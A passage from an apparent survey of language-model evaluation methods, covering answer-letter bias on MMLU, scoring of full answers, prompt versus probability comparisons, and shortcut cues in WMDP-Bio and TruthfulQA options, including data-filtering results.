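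Studdiford and Lupyan then changed only one noun in the scene. A food or drink is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader decides whether the food or drink gets "warmer" or "colder". The intended answer is always "colder", because turning on the stove doesn't heat something on the table. For coffee, 79% of people chose "colder", but for stew, fewer than 1% did. People cannot have been guessing, because guesses would split about evenly. A second group of participants also tended to repeat their errors when they saw the same question again.

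The researchers conclude that both people and models respond to the whole familiar scene instead of applying a general rule about what a stove heats. They do not claim that either cannot apply the rule. Someone who makes one of these mistakes can often recognize it after a moment's thought.

### Which attention heads matter

To find out what produces the similarity inside the models, Studdiford and Lupyan examined attention heads, the separate units that make up each layer's attention component. They made six variants of each original prompt. Three change the right answer, for example by replacing "north of" with "south of". The other three change a detail that should not matter, for instance by replacing the painting with a vase.

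They then recorded a head's activity on a variant and inserted it while the model processed the original prompt. If this changes the model's preference between the two options, the head carries information that the answer depends on. They called a head content-sensitive if swapping the supposedly irrelevant detail had the larger effect, and abstraction-sensitive if swapping the relation did. They estimated these effects with a simplified calculation so that they could analyze more models, and the estimates agreed closely with the results of disabling individual heads.

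In Gemma 4 12B, the activity of the content-sensitive heads predicted people's accuracy better than the activity of the abstraction-sensitive heads did. When the researchers switched off content-sensitive heads by setting their output to zero, the match between the model's preferences and people's accuracy fell quickly. Switching off abstraction-sensitive heads reduced the match less than switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads. The results were similar across the 15 models they analysed this way.

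This is good evidence that the models contain both kinds of information, and that the content-sensitive heads do more to make the models' choices resemble people's. It is weaker evidence about how people think, since two systems can make the same choices for different reasons. Across the 15 models, switching off content-sensitive heads reduced the preference for the right answer more than switching off random heads did, so some of the lost similarity may come from general damage to the model. These heads tend to be in earlier layers, so switching them off would also have left later layers with less information.

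The names of the two groups also depend on which details are irrelevant. Swapping a vase for a painting may make no difference when someone turns around, but coffee and stew are not equally likely to be hot at the start of a scene. A head that responds to this difference might carry useful knowledge about food.

### Are the intended answers right?

The stew scene has no clear answer because it does not give the stew's starting temperature. If the stew is hot, it will cool on the table. If it has just come out of the fridge, it will warm up, with or without the stove. If it is at room temperature, neither option is right. Participants could not answer that nothing changes, so they had to imagine the rest of the scene. People usually drink coffee hot, and someone who turns on a stove near a stew is probably about to heat it. On this reading, "colder" for coffee and "warmer" for stew are both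 sensible.

The soup results show how this can look like inconsistent reasoning. When the text said the soup was on the table, only 31% of people chose "colder" as the outcome. But when it said the soup got colder and asked where it had been, 95% chose the table over the stove. Both answers can be reasonable. Suppose a reader thinks soup has a 30% chance of getting colder on the table and a 1% chance on a lit stove. If the only options are "warmer" and "colder", the reader should expect soup on the table to get warmer. But if the two places are equally likely and the soup got colder, the chance that it was on the table is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.01), or 97%.

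Comparing across contexts, as EWoK does, would also treat these answers differently. Studdiford and Lupyan do not score their items this way, but their published results make it possible for some pairs. The last column below shows the option's lead over its alternative for Gemma 3 27B, as a log-ratio.

| Scene | Option | People who chose it | Lead in Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup on the stove, Ali turns on the stove | warmer | 85% | 42.8 |
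| Soup on the table, Ali turns on the stove | warmer | 69% | 30.0 |
| Glass on the table, Ali bumps the table | breaks | 75% | 32.0 |
| Glass on the floor, Ali bumps the table | breaks | 36% | 35.8 |

If the majority choice counts as the answer, people get one of the two soup scenes wrong. But they chose "warmer" more often for the soup on the stove than for the soup on the table, and "colder" more often for the soup on the table (31% compared with 15%), so as a group they would earn full credit under EWoK's rule. Gemma also shifted in the right direction, but its preference for "warmer" was much too strong for the shift to change its choice.

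With the glass, by contrast, most people were right about both scenes, but Gemma favoured "breaks" slightly more when the glass was already on the floor. A strong prior preference for "breaks" doesn't fully explain this error, because moving the glass to safety should have reduced that preference.

Some of the intended answers appear to be wrong. In one item, a painting is to Ali's left and someone moves it further left, yet the intended answer is that it ends up on Ali's right. Only 30% of people agreed. In another, a bowling ball is close to Ali, who throws it, and the intended answer is that it is still close, which only about 10% of people chose. A bowling ball does not fly far, but the question does not define "close".

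Other items have clear answers that people still get wrong. If Milwaukee is east of Ali after Ali turns around, it was also east of Ali before, but only 18% of participants chose "east". They probably treated "east" like "left", which does change when a person turns. EWoK had a similar dispute over an item about something north of a person called Chao.

Doubtful answers affect the correlation between people's and models' scores as well as the averages. If an intended answer is wrong, people and models that answer sensibly will both score badly on that item, which raises the correlation and makes them appear to share a weakness. Part of the lead of GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 over people may also come from agreeing with the researchers' reading of unclear scenes. The published examples do not show how common doubtful answers are, because they are the items on which people or Gemma did especially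 well or badly.

A clearer stove item would state that the stew is at room temperature, put it well away from the stove, and add "stays the same" as an option. If most people still chose "warmer", it would be much harder to attribute their answer to a flaw in the question.

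## MMLU: scoring letters, full answers and free text

Most exam-style tests of language models ask a question and list several answers, instead of presenting sentences to compare as EWoK does. The best known is MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, which Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020. It has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, including anatomy and computer security, and each question has four options. MMLU doesn't prescribe how a model should give its answer, so testers can choose between three formats:

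- The tester labels the options A to D and checks which letter the model finds most probable as the next token.
- The tester leaves out the list and compares the probabilities of the full answer texts, as in the first section.
- The model writes an answer, and a person or a program grades it.

Letters are convenient because each is a single token, so the length of the options doesn't directly affect the score. The model also processes all the options before it answers, which it needs to do if one of them is "all of the above". But a model can also have an answer prior for the letters themselves.

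### A preference for the letter A

Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance*, measured this prior in five models. They removed the question, replaced every option with the word "choice", and checked which letter each model preferred. They averaged over all 24 orders of the four letters to separate the effect of the letter from that of its position in the list, and found that all five models preferred A.

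The preference affected accuracy on the real questions. GPT-2 was right almost every time A was the correct letter and almost never otherwise. Its overall score was 23.1%, the same as the average share of questions per subject whose correct answer is A. Mistral and SOLAR, two newer models, showed the same pattern more weakly, and the two Llama models showed no significant difference between letters.

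Moore and colleagues tried to remove the bias with counterfactual prompting. The tester puts each letter into the prompt in turn, as in "answer A is the" and "answer B is the", and compares the probability that the next word is "best". As in EWoK, the scored word is always the same, so its prior probability doesn't affect the comparison. But a model may still give "best" a higher probability after "answer A is the", whatever option A contains, and subtracting the word's prior can't remove that bias.

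They also made Nvr-X-MMLU, which consists of four versions of MMLU. The correct answer is never A in the first version, never B in the second, and so on. In each version, they assigned the correct answer at random to one of the other three letters. A model's score is its lowest accuracy on the four versions, so a model that always answers A scores zero.

| Model | MMLU | Never A | Never B | Never C | Never D | MMLU with counterfactual prompting |
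|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 23.1% | 0.7% | 33.6% | 33.3% | 32.4% | 24.8% |
| Llama 2 | 34.8% | 31.4% | 39.8% | 34.6% | 41.7% | 26.0% |
| Mistral | 39.3% | 27.3% | 44.5% | 46.8% | 51.2% | 33.8% |
| SOLAR | 56.4% | 50.3% | 62.5% | 60.8% | 59.4% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3 | 57.4% | 56.0% | 58.6% | 57.1% | 62.9% | 34.1% |

Counterfactual prompting lowered Llama 3's score by 23 points, about the same as the gap between Llama 3 and Llama 2 with ordinary letter scoring. It weakened the correlation between the letters' priors and accuracy in every model except Llama 3, and for Mistral the correlation disappeared. But Mistral still had a strong preference for A, since with this method it scored only 10.7% on the version where the correct answer was never A, compared with 30% to 34% on the other versions.

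Nvr-X-MMLU detects such preferences well, but its scores don't allow a fair comparison between models. Suppose two models can each answer half the questions without guessing. On the rest, one always picks A and the other picks at random. The first gets 50% when the correct answer is never A and about 67% on the other versions, so its score is the lowest of these, 50%. The second gets 62.5% on every version. The test therefore removes all credit for lucky guesses from the first model but none from the second. Mistral's results resemble those of the first model. If it could answer 27.3% of the questions without guessing and picked A on the rest, it would score 51.5% on the last three versions, slightly more than it did.

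Moore and colleagues tested only small models, without giving them any solved examples. Testers usually put five solved questions before each MMLU question, which could change these results.

### How often answers change, and towards which letter

An overall preference for A can come from two kinds of behaviour. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) separates them by asking each question several times and rotating the options so that each appears once under every letter. If a model keeps choosing the same option, its answers fall equally on all the letters, so only questions where the chosen option changes can make the letters' shares uneven.

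The flip rate is the share of questions where the chosen option changes. The positional skew is the standard deviation of the letters' shares among the answers to those questions. Ok and colleagues prove that

standard deviation of the letters' shares among all answers = flip rate × positional skew

The two invented models below both answer A 40% of the time and the other letters 20% each.

| | Model X | Model Y |
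|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 20% | 80% |
| Share of A in the answers to flipping questions | 100% | 43.75% |
| Positional skew | 0.433 | 0.108 |
| Standard deviation for all answers | 0.087 | 0.087 |

Model X gives a stable answer to most questions and always picks A on the rest. Model Y changes its answer to most questions but picks A only slightly more often than the other letters. A bias score based on how often each letter is picked would be the same for both.

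Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, provides a real example of a flip. When asked which type of energy a radiator gives off, it answered A in all four rotations, so it was right when A was "heat" and wrong when A was "light", "solar" or "electrical". The content of the options still affected its probabilities, since "heat" had 32% to 44% of the probability in the three rotations it got wrong.

Ok and colleagues tested 41 models with public weights on 12 benchmarks, including 535 MMLU questions. More accurate models flipped less often (the rank correlation was −0.95), and within a benchmark, flips clustered on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities. The positional skew followed the model's estimated preference for certain letters. This suggests that uncertainty about the answer leads to flips, while the letter preference determines which option the model switches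 to.

Different methods correct for the two factors. The existing method PriDe estimates the letter prior from a few questions and divides it out. Another method presents each question twice, with the options in a given order and in reverse, then picks the option with the highest product of its two probabilities. With four options, an option listed at A in one order is at D in the other, and one listed at B is at C. This cancels a preference that declines steadily from A to D, but not a preference for A and D over B and C.

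The table shows averages for benchmarks with at least three options. The second column shows how much accuracy varies when the tester puts every correct answer under the same letter. The third shows how often two models change places in the ranking when the options rotate.

| Correction | Accuracy range across letters (points) | Pairs of models that change places | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in questions always answered wrongly (points) |
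|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 15.4% | – | – |
| PriDe | 9.6 | 15.4% | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Reversed order | 8.2 | 10.6% | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversed order | 5.3 | 10.6% | +2.9 | +6.6 |

PriDe reduces the accuracy range about as much as reversing the order does, but it hardly changes the flip rate. Reversing the order eliminates about a third of the flips. However, the last column shows that the model consistently gives a wrong answer to many of the questions that stop flipping, so a more stable model isn't necessarily more accurate.

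As described in the section on PROST, Xwin-LM 7B scored much lower on a two-option test when it had to be right with the options in both orders. If its accuracy was the same in each order, the drop means that it changed its answer on about 55% of the questions when the options were swapped. The scores don't show whether it leaned towards one letter or was uncertain.

Recent closed models seem to have much less of this problem. Ok and colleagues gave three of them the MMLU questions with the answer options in different orders, and also repeated one order unchanged. GPT-6.1 Sol changed its answer 1.6% of the time when the order changed and 1.7% of the time when the same prompt was repeated. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures were 6.7% and 6.2%. Only GPT-6 Luna changed its answer clearly more often when the order changed (21.0% compared with 16.8%). A cautious statistical test found no significant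 preference for any letter in the three models.

### Patterns in the solved examples

The solved examples before a question can also suggest a letter. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, tested this with 1,000 questions made of random words. Each has four options, also made of random words, and the "correct" one is random, so a model should score about 25%.

They gave 13 models five solved examples before each question. With the correct answers in their original, mixed positions, the models scored about 25%. When they moved the correct answer to the same position in the examples and the test question, several models had median scores above 95%, and none averaged below 40%. Some models, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS, explicitly referred to the earlier answers in their reasoning.

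This experiment shows that a tester can reveal the answers by placing them carelessly. It doesn't show that models follow the examples on questions they can answer, because following the examples is reasonable when a question has no meaning.

Nowak and colleagues suggest replacing the letters with dashes and asking the model to repeat the full text of its chosen option. A small program then finds the listed option closest in meaning to the model's answer. With this method, eight of the 13 models averaged about 25% on the meaningless questions. Asking for the full text helped more than removing the letters.

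On real tests, the method reduced the variance in accuracy across positions of the correct answer to about a third, averaged over five benchmarks. The variance also fell for nine of the 13 models on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science where the researchers had not moved the answers in the examples. But on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with ten options, it fell for only seven, and the average hardly changed.

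### When several wordings share the probability

Comparing the probabilities of the full answer texts avoids the letters, but a language model spreads its probability over every possible answer, including ones that aren't options. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a question about what someone should use to submerge himself in water. The options are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". A person would pick "whirlpool bath", but the model gives much of the probability to "bathtub", which isn't listed. This can leave "whirlpool bath" with a lower probability than a common word such as "puddle".

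Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. It happens because the probabilities of all possible texts add up to 1, so different wordings of the same answer take probability from each other. For example, when asked for the most populous country in North America, GPT-3 correctly gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but it gave "U.S. of A." a lower probability than "Canada".

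Testers mainly use three scores to compare full texts:

raw score = log P(option | question)

length-normalised score = log P(option | question) / number of tokens in the option

mutual-information score = log P(option | question) − log P(option | neutral prompt)

The third score is the pointwise mutual information from the section on EWoK. The neutral prompt is usually a short phrase such as "the answer is:". Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 gave wildly varying estimates without such a phrase, because they had not learned to predict isolated fragments of text.

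In this invented example, the question is "What does a ship's crew look at to see which way is north?" The right answer is "the binnacle", the stand that holds a ship's compass, but the model gives most of the probability to "the compass".

| Option | Tokens | Raw score | Length-normalised score | Log-probability after neutral prompt | Mutual-information score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the sea | 2 | **−4.0** | −2.0 | −5.0 | 1.0 |
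| the light at the end of the tunnel | 8 | −9.6 | **−1.2** | −10.0 | 0.4 |
| the binnacle | 4 | −9.0 | −2.25 | −15.0 | **6.0** |

The raw score favours "the sea" because it is short and common. Length normalisation favours the stock phrase because its later words are easy to predict from its earlier ones. The mutual-information score favours "the binnacle", which is about 400 times as probable with the question as without it.

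The mutual-information score doesn't always choose the right option. The table shows results for the largest GPT-3 model on five tests. CommonsenseQA has five options per question and the others have four. In the second column, the model picks the option with the highest probability after the neutral prompt, without seeing the question.

| Test | Question hidden | Raw | Length-normalised | Mutual information |
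|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 43.5% | 57.6% | **77.2%** | 53.5% |
| ARC Easy | 36.2% | **73.5%** | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| ARC Challenge | 22.6% | 40.2% | 43.2% | **45.5%** |
| CommonsenseQA | 16.3% | 61.0% | 57.4% | **66.7%** |
| OpenBookQA | 10.6% | 33.2% | 43.8% | **58.0%** |

In these five tests, subtracting the prior helps when the prior alone does worse than guessing and hurts when the prior does better. On OpenBookQA, the most probable option is usually wrong, so subtracting the prior raises the raw score by almost 25 points. HellaSwag asks for the right continuation of a text, and many of its wrong options are strange even without that text. The prior helps to reject them, and subtracting it discards this information. Subtraction also hurts on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, because many right answers are stock phrases that are probable even without the question.

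The best-scoring method is therefore not always the best measure of knowledge. A model that rejects a HellaSwag ending because the ending reads oddly may not have used the preceding text at all. Choosing a scoring method because it gives the highest accuracy has the same flaw as choosing a LAMA template that way, since the accuracy can be higher because the method suits the test rather than because it measures knowledge better.

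Holtzman and colleagues reversed a two-option test called COPA to check whether competition between wordings explains the weakness of the raw score. The original gives two possible reasons why a bar closed, "it was crowded" and "it was 3am". In the reversed version, they put each reason first and scored the same words, "the bar closed", after both. All three scores then give identical results because the scored text doesn't change.

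They conclude that competition is the main reason the raw score does worse, but the evidence is mixed. If they are right, the raw score should rise in the reversed test, where wordings no longer compete. It rose by 4 points for the largest GPT-2 model but fell by 1.6 points for the largest GPT-3 model. The reversed sentences are less natural, which may have hidden part of the benefit.

### Asking for a judgement

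A tester can compare the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences, or show the model both sentences and ask which is better. Hu and Levy's 2023 paper *Prompt-based methods may underestimate large language models’ linguistic generalizations* compared these methods in six models, three of Google's Flan-T5 models and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. In one of its four experiments, the model had to choose between "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". Other experiments tested next-word prediction and grammar.

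Reading the probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results. The two methods agreed less as the task moved further from predicting the next word. Their correlation was as high as 0.79 when the model only had to name the next word, but between 0.22 and 0.24 when it had to judge which of two sentences was better English.

Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to such a question doesn't prove that a model lacks the relevant knowledge. The model may have learned the pattern but be unable to report it. EWoK's results fit this explanation, since the models it tested also did better when the researchers compared probabilities.

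This is less true of recent models. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) tested 17 models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families on which word a sentence should stress. For example, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a better answer to "Who did Phil give a book to?" than "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator". The test used 282 pairs and eight ways of marking stress, such as capitals and italics.

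Comparing the probabilities of the two sentences again worked better for the smaller models, but asking the model to choose between them was significantly better for some larger ones. The best result was 95.3%, for Gemma 4 31B. Pasternak asked each question in both orders and added the log-probabilities, so a fixed preference for the letter A or B could not explain the result.

He suggests that these models can interpret bold or capital letters in a prompt but seldom produce unexpected ones, which makes the probabilities of both sentences less reliable. To test this, he marked the stressed word with random symbols instead. Both methods became less accurate, but accuracy fell more for the probabilities than for asking. Asking was significantly better in 12 of the 34 combinations of model and prompt, up from 5.

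Other studies also found that size matters. According to Pasternak's summary, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) found that asking can be slightly better than comparing probabilities for sufficiently large models. Bondielli and colleagues found that accuracy rose much faster with size when they asked models directly (see the section on BEAR).

*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an apparent exception for small models. Asking produced higher scores in nearly all models, including most Flan-T5 models. The score was the share of cases in which a model accepted an inference, such as the one from "some" to "not all". A model that agrees with everything would score 100%, so the higher scores could partly reflect a tendency to say yes.

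Neither method therefore gives a reliable lower or upper bound on what a model has learned. A tester with access to the probabilities can use both methods and investigate the items on which they disagree. For closed models, testers often have only the written answer. *CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested knowledge of French regions by taking the most probable letter from 32 models with public weights and the written letter from three models available only through an online service. The best model in the first group averaged 75.6% and the best in the second 95.2%. The difference in scoring could explain part of this gap, but probably not most of it.

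### Grading written answers

A model that only has to write a letter can still lose the point after choosing the right option. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, reports that this sometimes happened because of the format of the answer. It happened more with small models and those with extra medical training, but even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt asked for a short answer. The researchers wrote a more tolerant grading program that also accepts the option's full text and tries to detect negation, so that it doesn't count a rejected option as the answer.

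Removing the options makes a test harder. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) put the same questions about one day's news to six models with and without options, which gave 850 pairs of answers. The models were right 86.9% of the time with options and 70.2% to 71.1% without them, depending on which language model graded the answers. If each question had four options, blind guessing on the questions the models missed without options would raise 71% to only about 78%. The models must therefore also have used at least partial knowledge or cues in the options to recognise some right answers or rule out wrong ones.

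The six models ranked the same in both formats. However, *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that switching to written answers changed the ranking of leading models and lowered their scores considerably. A test of six models on one day's questions is too small to show that the format never affects a ranking, especially among models with similar scores.

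That study recommends giving the grader a reference answer and asking whether the model's answer matches it. This method agreed with human grading better than multiple choice or a language model grading without a reference did. According to the survey of earlier work in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), graders without a reference tend to accept too many wrong answers. A grader with a reference may instead reject a correct answer because it is less specific than the reference or gives only some of several possible answers.

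In the news study, the three graders (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro) all agreed on 94.7% of the answers. The grades were consistent, but all three graders compared the answers with the same reference, so they could all make the same mistake if it was wrong or incomplete. This matters for MMLU because, as Moore and colleagues note, earlier researchers found numerous factual errors in it. Some questions, such as "Which of the following is true?", also have no definite answer without their options. A tester who wants written answers has to rewrite these questions or leave them out, and the scores then no longer cover the same test.

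## WMDP-Bio: questions answered from the options alone

Safety researchers use WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, to support claims that a model lacks certain knowledge, whereas testers usually use exams such as MMLU to find out what a model knows. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to measure knowledge that people could misuse and to test methods of removing that knowledge from models. According to *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026), it has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 are about biosecurity. The biosecurity questions, called WMDP-Bio, cover background facts that experts chose as a harmless stand-in for dangerous biological knowledge. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses blindly should score about 25%.

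A shortcut that raises scores on this test makes a model look more dangerous than it is. An obstacle that lowers scores is worse, because a developer might release a model believing it lacks knowledge it has. A low score doesn't show that the knowledge is missing, because scores are only a lower bound on what a model knows, as the first section argued. A wrong answer may only mean that the question failed to bring the fact out.

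### Removing a subject from the training text

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether developers can keep a model ignorant of a subject by removing text about it before training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One model trained on unfiltered text. Another, the "strong filter" model, trained on text from which a program had removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of specialist words. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage.

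The "weak filter" model had the same main stage. In the final stage, a classifier reviewed the documents the word list had flagged and restored many of them, so the filter removed only about 5%.

Before comparing the models, the researchers checked whether a model could answer some WMDP-Bio questions without the relevant knowledge. Always choosing the longest option gave a score of 46%.

The following invented item shows how this can happen. The question is "Why do bakers cut the top of a loaf before baking it?", and the options are:

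- To make it sweeter
- To let the dough expand along the cut instead of tearing at a weak point
- To keep the yeast alive
- To add salt

Someone who sees only the options could pick the second because it is the longest. Question writers often add detail to the right answer to make it strictly true, and take less care over the wrong ones. A reader could also guess the question from "dough", "cut" and "yeast" and then answer it, or reject the third option by knowing that baking kills yeast. Of these three methods, only picking the longest option requires no knowledge of baking.

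### Finding questions that models can answer blind

To find questions that can be answered from the options alone, O'Brien and colleagues used a choices-only baseline, in which a model sees the options but not the question. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. All three were right on the same 405 of the 1,273 questions (31.81%). If their successes had been independent, they would all have been right on only about 179 (0.5467 × 0.5138 × 0.5012 × 1,273). The models therefore tended to succeed on the same questions, which suggests that the options for those questions contain clues to the answer.

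The researchers removed these 405 questions and kept the other 868 as a harder version of the test. The table shows how their own models did when given both the questions and the options.

| Model | All 1,273 questions | The 405 removed | The 868 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |

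(The strong filter's scores on the two subsets imply 39.28% overall, so the published 39.91% is probably a small error.)

On the full test, the strong filter seems to remove more knowledge than the weak one. On the 868 questions, the weak filter seems to remove more, but the difference is only 0.81 points, or seven questions. A score near 34% on this many questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the difference is no evidence that the weak filter works better. The strong filter's advantage on the full test comes entirely from the removed questions, where its model gave 31 fewer right answers.

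The two filters lowered the score on the 868 questions by 8.5 and 9.3 points, about four times the standard error of such a difference. Both filtered models still scored well above 25%, so they either had learned some of the relevant facts or could pick the right option in other ways.

Some of what remained may be ordinary biology. The researchers built their word list from a collection of papers that Li and colleagues had released with WMDP. *SHRED* (2026), which presents a method for removing knowledge from trained models, checked how well the collection covers the test. For 92.9% of the WMDP-Bio questions, at least one long word from the right answer appears in the collection, but many of these matches are coincidences. A substantial share of WMDP's questions depend on knowledge outside the collection, so a model could still answer them even if a developer removed every document in it.

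### Checking for other causes of a low score

A filtered model could also do badly because it has had less practice with multiple-choice questions. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues further trained the unfiltered and weak-filter models on 98,764 items from MMLU's training set, after removing any the word list flagged. On the 868 questions, the unfiltered model improved by 2.07 points and the weak-filter model by 1.96. The gap between them hardly changed, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain it.

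The researchers also made a version that doesn't show the list of options. They used OpenAI's o3 to exclude 197 questions that make no sense without the list, such as those with "all of the above" as an option. For the other 1,076, they scored each answer separately by its length-normalised log-probability. The unfiltered model scored 36.34%, and the filtered models scored about as well as blind guessing.

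This version prevents a model from comparing the options, but it is also harder for models that know the subject. Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.43% on the full test, 64.63% on the 868 questions and 46.28% on this version. A model with partial knowledge might therefore fall to chance in this format even if it can recognise some right answers in a list. This seems to be true of the filtered models, since they beat chance on the 868 questions.

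Scoring the answers separately may not remove the length cue either, because dividing by the number of tokens can favour long answers whose later words are easy to predict (see the previous section). A tester could check for this by scoring the same answers without their questions.

Both corrections also lower the scores, which makes it easier to claim that the model lacks the knowledge. A developer who reported only the lowest of the three results would be making the strongest version of that claim, even though that result is the weakest evidence that the model cannot use the knowledge.

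### What a right answer without the question proves

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) showed four models, including Llama 2 70B, a few solved examples and then tested them on the options alone from MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC's harder science questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the model did significantly better than always giving the most common letter, by up to 33 points. The researchers then tested three possible explanations.

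The first possible explanation was that the models had memorised the test. To check this, the researchers showed them each question with the options left blank, omitted or all replaced with the right answer. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well, and the models barely beat the baseline even once. However, the check would miss a model that remembered the text of the right answer but not its letter, because that model would fail all three versions and still recognise the answer in a normal list.

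The second explanation was that some options look right or wrong on their own. To test this, the researchers had the models judge each option separately as true or false, then converted the judgements into a score. A model that accepted two options, including the right one, earned half a point, the same as if it had guessed between them. A model that rejected all four earned a quarter. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw the four options together, so they must have gained something from comparing them. On HellaSwag, two of the three models did better with separate options. People wrote HellaSwag's right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may reveal many of the wrong answers.

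The third possible explanation was that the models worked out the missing question. The researchers asked each model to write a question that fitted the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this gave about the same accuracy as answering from the options directly. They also examined 50 ARC items that Llama 2 had got right this way. In 43 of them, one of the options answered the question Llama 2 had written, and in 42% of those 43, that question had the same meaning as the original. In 50 items that Llama 2 got wrong, its question never had the same meaning as the original.

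Newer models seem to do this more often. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the options and examined the reasoning that three of them wrote before answering. GPT-5 got 55.7% of the ARC items right. When a model guessed the missing question and then chose the right answer, its guess matched the original 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with 9% and 13% when it chose a wrong answer.

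Some of the reasoning was shallower. Given the options of a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because the others belong in a kitchen, which is the odd-one-out pattern from PROST. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which was also a correct answer, the model picked the bottle. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence, because a model may not reach its answer in the way it describes.

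An item that a model can answer without seeing the question may still measure something. If the model rejects three options because it has learned that they are false, it is using knowledge of the subject, though perhaps not the fact that the question asks about.

### Did the removed questions measure knowledge?

O'Brien and colleagues' results are a more direct test for WMDP-Bio, because the researchers changed the models' training text. Removing biology text should not affect a model's ability to pick the longest option. If the 405 removed questions measured only tricks of this kind, the filtered models should have done as well on them as the unfiltered one.

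The filtered models did much worse on the removed questions than the unfiltered model, which scored 48.3 points above chance. The strong filter cut this margin by half, to 24.1 points, and the weak filter cut it by a third, to 31.8. On the 868 other questions, both filters cut the margin by about half, from 18.2 points to 9.7 and 8.9. The loss of biology text under the strong filter reduced the margin by about the same proportion on both sets of questions.

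These questions therefore measured some knowledge, and dropping them discards useful evidence about what filtering does. But the models in this comparison saw the questions as well as the options, so the comparison does not show how the three screening models found the answers without the questions. Giving the filtered models only the options would help to answer that. If their scores on this test also fell, knowledge of biology must have helped the unfiltered model recognise the right answers, whereas if the scores stayed the same, the unfiltered model was more likely to be using the length or style of the options.

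### Patterns in the answers to TruthfulQA

Another test used for safety, TruthfulQA, shows how much patterns in the options can raise a model's score. Its questions cover subjects on which people often hold false beliefs. In the original multiple-choice version, each question had one right answer and usually four or five wrong ones, many of which were paraphrases of each other.

In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that two rules could in theory be used to answer 79.6% of a sample of questions from the options alone. The first is to reject any option that implies another. For example, if "Yes, with a magnet" were right, "Yes" would be right too, so the longer answer cannot be the only correct one. The second is to pick the odd one out. A simple program that used a language model to apply these rules scored about two thirds, compared with 22% for random guessing.

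*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a reply from TruthfulQA's creators, introduced a version that pairs each right answer with one wrong one. It also argued that models had probably not exploited the old patterns much, because nearly all the models tested scored higher on the new version. This argument is weak because blind guessing gives 50% with two options but at most 20% with five or more, so scores could rise even if the models had lost a useful shortcut.

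The new version has patterns of its own. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple statistical classifier on six features of the answers, including their length and how many negations and hedging words they contain. Without the questions, it labelled answers as right or wrong with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Negation was by far the most useful feature. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the right answers begin with a negation, but only 6% of the wrong ones do. This is partly because the truthful reply to a question about a myth is often "No".

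Greater length can also be a sign that an answer is false. In HaluEval, which tests whether models can detect invented answers, Namjoo and colleagues found that the false answers averaged 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3. A model that had learned from WMDP-Bio to prefer long answers would do very badly on HaluEval.

Namjoo and colleagues removed the TruthfulQA pairs that most strengthened these patterns. Their classifier did little better than chance on the remaining 476 of the 790 pairs. But its six features cannot capture every cue. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, a small language model trained on the options alone reached 83% on the two-option TruthfulQA. The same method scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of MMLU-Pro's extra wrong options, which may have made them easier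 to recognise.

That study also tested a cleaned version of HellaSwag, made by choosing items that were harder for models to answer from the options alone. The trained model scored 93% on it, compared with 87% on the original. The cleaning had reduced the cues that an untrained model used, but left many that a model could learn from examples.

### Screening against one model

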